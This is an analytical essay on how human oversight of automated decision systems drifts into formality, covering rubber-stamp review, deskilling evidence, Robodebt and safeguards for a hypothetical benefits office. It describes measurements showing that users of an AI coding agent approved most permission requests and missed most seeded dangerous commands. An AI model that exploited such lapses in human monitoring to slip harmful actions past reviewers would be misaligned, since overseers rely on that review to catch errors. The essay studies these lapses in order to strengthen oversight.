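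Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that ordinary controls are poor at detecting changes in a system's practical role. An approval or risk register entry records that an organisation once reviewed the system for a defined purpose. If its role then changes, the paperwork stays in order because no new purchase has triggered a review. For example, a company might adopt a model to summarise documents and end up using it under the original approval to rank them, which has different legal consequences. Erpenbach gives no figures for how often this happens.

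### Four kinds of change

Reviewers who used to judge each case can come to approve most cases without reading them. They are still in the loop, so the change does not appear on the organisation chart.

A person's role can also shift from in the loop to on the loop, when a veto window or occasional monitoring replaces required approval. This shift often becomes easier as review grows less thorough. Once reviewers approve nearly everything, mandatory approval seems only to add delay, and a manager has a good argument for dropping it.

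The purpose of an oversight role can change while the daily work stays much the same. An office may hire reviewers to correct errors, then come to rely on them to supply reasons for its decision letters, to take the blame when the system fails (as a "moral crumple zone"), or to label training data for the system's next version. Reviewers who have only the powers and information needed to correct errors will probably do the new job badly.

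Finally, the system can change while the reviewers' work and its purpose stay the same. The supplier may update the model, or the office may connect a new data source or extend the system to another type of claim. What the reviewers have learned about the system's mistakes is then out of date.

### How departures become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a process of this kind in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The design of the shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for any erosion of their rubber seals. When engineers found erosion after early flights, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. Each safe return made the next bad finding easier to accept. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. The engineers' shared idea of what was normal had shifted, so they did not knowingly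 break rules.

A benefits reviewer can learn in a single busy afternoon to approve recommendations without reading the files. When 95 per cent of recommendations are right, a reviewer who approves 20 cases unread has a better than one in three chance that all 20 are correct. If one is wrong, the reviewer may never hear about it. Skipping the files therefore seems to work, and the reviewer comes to trust the system because of its average accuracy, which is very little evidence of whether the reviewer would catch the wrong recommendations.

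Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a failure between groups. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook used the term *practical drift* to describe how local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Units had adapted the rules to their own work, often sensibly, and this did little harm until they had to rely on one another. Then each assumed the others were still following the written rules.

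Layered oversight is vulnerable to practical drift. Reviewers might skim renewals because they know an auditor samples them, while the auditor samples fewer because reviewers are supposed to read every file. Both decisions are reasonable given what each side believes about the other, but together they mean that nobody checks the renewals carefully.

Caseloads and cost targets both create pressure to shorten reviews. A budget holder sees the cost of reviewers every month but rarely sees an error they missed, so cutting review time appears to save money without doing harm. In software engineering, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports from interviews that the work of validating AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

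Liability rules can preserve a human oversight role or discourage the reviewer from exercising judgement in it. Crootof and colleagues list them among both the laws that encourage institutions to keep a person in the loop and the laws that discourage it. If a human signature protects the institution, it has a reason to keep paying reviewers after they have stopped improving decisions. Reviewers have a reason to stop disagreeing with the system if following it protects them. Both incentives could easily exist in the same institution, which would then keep its reviewers but get almost no judgement from them.

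### From approving each action to watching

Some of the most detailed measurements of people moving from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight come from programmers. Claude Code is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software for users. Until August 2026, users had to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions.

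The more experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The behaviour of its own staff seems to fit that account. Between August and December 2025, they went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

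That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of good monitoring. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the tool was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who complete 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They also don't show how many mistakes users missed.

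Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the tool's permission requests. Most of those requests may be safe, so the company tested directly whether people catch dangerous ones. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

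Anthropic then made the automated check the default on several of its plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Many users had already chosen to stop approving actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that skipped permission requests.

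The experiment is good evidence that this form of approval had become a formality. It is weaker evidence about human review in general, because the testers had none of their own projects at risk and the comparison was with people clicking through dozens of small requests. It also measured catch rates but not false-override rates. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the tool's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. People may therefore still be useful for reviewing a few large choices, even where they are no longer an effective check on hundreds of small ones.

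Firms elsewhere expect to make a similar move. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, energy and banking. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default for generative AI, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One bank required a human in the loop as company policy. A practitioner in defence surveillance said that national law kept a person responsible for lethal decisions, but that the law would change quickly in an active conflict. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, so the study cannot show what share of firms have such plans.

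An engineering consultant who works on underwater vehicles said the usual plan is to keep people in the loop at the start, then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows. In one case where this went wrong, he said, engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests, so their confidence came from tests of a less autonomous vehicle. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its own emergency stop.

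Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop does not necessarily make their job easier. Baum and Laux point out that someone on the loop has to stay vigilant without the involvement that comes from taking part in each decision. The person has to know what is happening in a process they are not shaping, and step in with less practice than they used to have. A firm planning this move should therefore design and test the new role as carefully as the old one.

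### Losing skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that lack of practice had reduced doctors' skill. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

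Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation and other trends could still explain it, because each period lasted only three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but these were so rare that a modest fall would have been hard to detect.

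A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | While using it | After its removal |
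|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors did better with the software, and neither group did significantly worse once they no longer had it. But the trial could not rule out a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent for the experienced doctors. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have relied on it too little for their performance to suffer when it was removed.

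Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear when people work unaided again. Doctors who give up the software would then regain their skill, but an institution could still struggle if the software failed suddenly, before its staff had time to readjust.

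The evidence for lasting loss of skill is therefore thin, and it comes from a task that depends heavily on visual attention. A benefits office can't assume that its reviewers will lose a fifth of their ability, or that they will lose none. New staff may also never acquire the skill, a problem that neither study examined. Some of the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed worried about this in software. One said that AI made senior engineers more productive and junior ones less effective, because juniors lacked the understanding to check its output.

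### Seeing cases as the system sees them

Reviewers can lose their independence even if they keep their skill. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has come to judge danger by the early-warning system's criteria. Even the clinician's decision to override the system could not have taken the same form without it. Baum and Laux treat independence as a matter of degree, and suggest considering whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means.

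In the benefits office, the screen might sort claimants into "engaged" and "not engaged". After a year, a reviewer telephoning a claimant may think in those terms and ask about missed appointments before asking whether anything has happened at home. An override rate would not reveal this change, but the office would be more likely to notice it if someone who had never used the screen read the same files and listed the facts that mattered.

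*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large Dutch agencies, including the one that handled student grants. Officials at first judged applications individually. Later they entered data into screens that narrowed their choices, and eventually the computer processed most cases without them. Discretion had moved from caseworkers to the people who turned the law into software.

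When a benefits system records a missed interview as a yes-or-no field, its designers have made a decision that a caseworker might have made differently for different claimants. This can be an improvement, because the designers' rule is consistent and the office can inspect it. But if the rule is bad, it harms everyone it covers, not just the claimants on one caseworker's list.

### Robodebt

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, the welfare department compared the incomes people had reported with tax records, and staff manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to provide pay details. The department could raise a debt only after this review.

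According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services developed the new scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments, records that the scheme began as a pilot that year and continued until late 2019 in several versions, one of which had "Manual Intervention" in its name. Under the scheme, the department began treating the tax data as its main evidence of income and could raise a debt from it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

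The scheme also relied on averaging annual income over 26 fortnights. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, the scheme would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. It would then calculate a debt that the person did not owe.

Under the robodebt scheme, the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP News' *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a later Royal Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. AAP News' *Compensation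 payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes planned legislation to make compensation for about 125,000 people tax-free.

Robodebt treated a data mismatch as proof of a debt, whereas previously a mismatch had only shown compliance officers where to investigate. The officers' role had worked because they gathered facts that the system did not have and that were needed to establish a debt. Removing them therefore sped up the decision but also changed its basis. Bringing people back only to approve debts calculated from averaged income would have done little good, because their approval would not have made the averages more accurate.

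### Adaptation or drift

Ministers and officials decided on Robodebt, so it was not role drift in the strict sense, but it was unlawful. A formal decision shows that somebody is responsible for a change. To be a justified adaptation, the change must also be lawful, and there must be evidence that the new arrangement achieves a purpose the institution is willing to state. Anthropic formally decided to change its default and had a good deal of evidence for doing so.

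| Change | Justified adaptation | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Less review per case | The office has tested shorter reviews and they catch as many errors | The caseload grows and nobody changes the role |
| From in the loop to on it | The law allows it, and the office has compared both arrangements | Reviewers stop opening files, or a supervisor introduces a veto window to clear a backlog |
| New purpose | The director names the purpose and provides the powers and information it requires | Someone finds a new use for the reviewers' signatures |
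| New system beneath the role | The office tests the new version with its reviewers before using it | An update arrives overnight under the old approval |

Some informal changes to a reviewer's role are improvements. For example, reviewers might discover that one payroll company sends bad figures and start checking its claimants first, without asking permission. Punishing them would teach staff to hide such changes. The office should find out about these changes, test those that matter, and write the good ones into the procedure.

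### The benefits office in its second year

In this example, the office keeps its original arrangement, in which ten reviewers open every file, and then takes over claims from neighbouring districts. It now has 3,000 cases a day and the same 3,600 minutes of staff time, or 1.2 minutes per case. The system is still wrong 5 per cent of the time. All figures are illustrative, including the lower catch rate and false-override rate for hurried reviewers.

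| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Minutes per case | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| False-override rate | 2% | 1% |
| Overrides a day | 49 | 58 or 59 |
| Errors after review | 39 | 148 or 149 |
| Errors removed by review | 11 | 1 or 2 |

Ten people now work all day to remove one or two errors. A monthly report of overrides would show about a fifth more than in the first year, and might present the increase as a sign of vigilance.

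Because reviewers rarely disagree with the system, the manager proposes that renewals take effect overnight unless someone objects. If reviewers went back to spending 3.6 minutes on each file, they would open 1,000 cases and leave 2,000 unopened. That might be an improvement, because the 1,000 would get a proper review and the office could choose the least certain ones. But renewals would no longer need a reviewer's approval to take effect. Reviewers could only stop them by objecting, and only the director should be able to authorise that change.

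Meanwhile, the supplier asks for the reviewers' decisions to train the next version of the system. Reviewers now approve 120 of the 150 wrong recommendations, and these would enter the training data as correct answers. Because reviewers agree with the system in about 98 per cent of cases, the supplier could also measure the system against their decisions and report 98 per cent accuracy when the true figure is 95. To produce useful labels, the office would need a smaller number of cases that people had decided carefully without seeing the recommendation.

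The mixed arrangement of automatic renewals and human decisions would have coped better with growth, but not indefinitely. At three times the volume, its eight reviewers would have 480 stops and disputed or uncertain cases a day, with 6 minutes for each instead of 18. The appeals officer would have 30 appeals a day instead of ten, with 12 minutes for each instead of 36. Only the auditor could work much as before, because a random sample of 400 automatic renewals a month detects a rise in the error rate about equally well whether the sample is drawn from 17,000 renewals or 50,000.

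### Defences against drift

The director of the benefits office could sign a short statement of the reviewers' purpose, with an end date. It would say that reviewers decide every recommended stop to payments in order to prevent wrong ones, that they have an average of 18 minutes for each, and that the role ends on 31 December unless the director renews it based on new test results. If the role lapses, new stops could wait and payments continue until the director renews or replaces it. Continuing the payments costs the office money, which gives the director a reason to act in time. Someone outside the review team should attach the test results, or the renewal could become as much a formality as the reviews.

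The office should track minutes per case, cases per reviewer, how often reviewers approve without opening a document, and who uses their decisions, and compare each with what was originally approved. Most of these figures are already in its logs. If the caseload tripled steadily over twelve months and total review time stayed the same, time per case would fall by about 9 per cent a month. An alarm set to sound when time per case fell 10 per cent from the previous month would never go off, but one set at 20 per cent below the approved time would sound in the third month. Comparing each month with the last repeats the mistake that Vaughan described, because the standard shifts with the practice.

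A test result from the first year is weak evidence of how reviewers perform now, when they have a third of the time they had then. The office should repeat its seeded cases every few months and after any large change. It should also spread them through the day, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment did much worse as requests accumulated. A fall in the catch rate from 60 to 20 per cent would be obvious within a week.

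If each reviewer decided one case a day without the system, at 18 minutes each, this practice would take 5 per cent of the office's staff time. It may do little to preserve skill. In the Polish study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell after the software arrived, even though nearly half of the examinations still took place without it. Practice without feedback may not be enough, so a colleague should check the answers and go through the mistakes with the reviewer. The results would also show the office whether its staff could still do the job if the system failed, which is useful to know even if the practice preserves no skill.

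Erpenbach recommends treating major model updates, a change of provider and new links with other tools as events that may reopen a system's approval. Each review should record which decisions the system now influences and whether its role is still the one the board approved. The benefits office should also treat a rise in volume or any new use of the reviewers' decisions as such an event. Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers should regulate people and machines as one system instead of just inserting a person. Re-approval should likewise cover staffing and caseload as well as the software.

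If the list of triggers is long and the supplier updates the system every week, the director will soon be approving updates without reading them. To avoid this, the office could first run each new version on 1,000 closed cases with known answers. If only a handful of recommendations changed and none became a wrong stop, the compliance officer could accept the update. Otherwise, the update would go to the director and the reviewers would be tested again. Old cases cannot show how the new version handles a type of claim the office has never had, so extending the system to new types of claim should always require full approval.

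A change of purpose needs the director's signature even when the software and caseload stay the same. If the supplier wants training labels, the request should specify how many minutes the labelling will take and who will provide that time. If managers have begun to rely on reviewers mainly to have somebody to blame, the director will have to state that as the role's purpose on the renewal form, and few directors would sign it.
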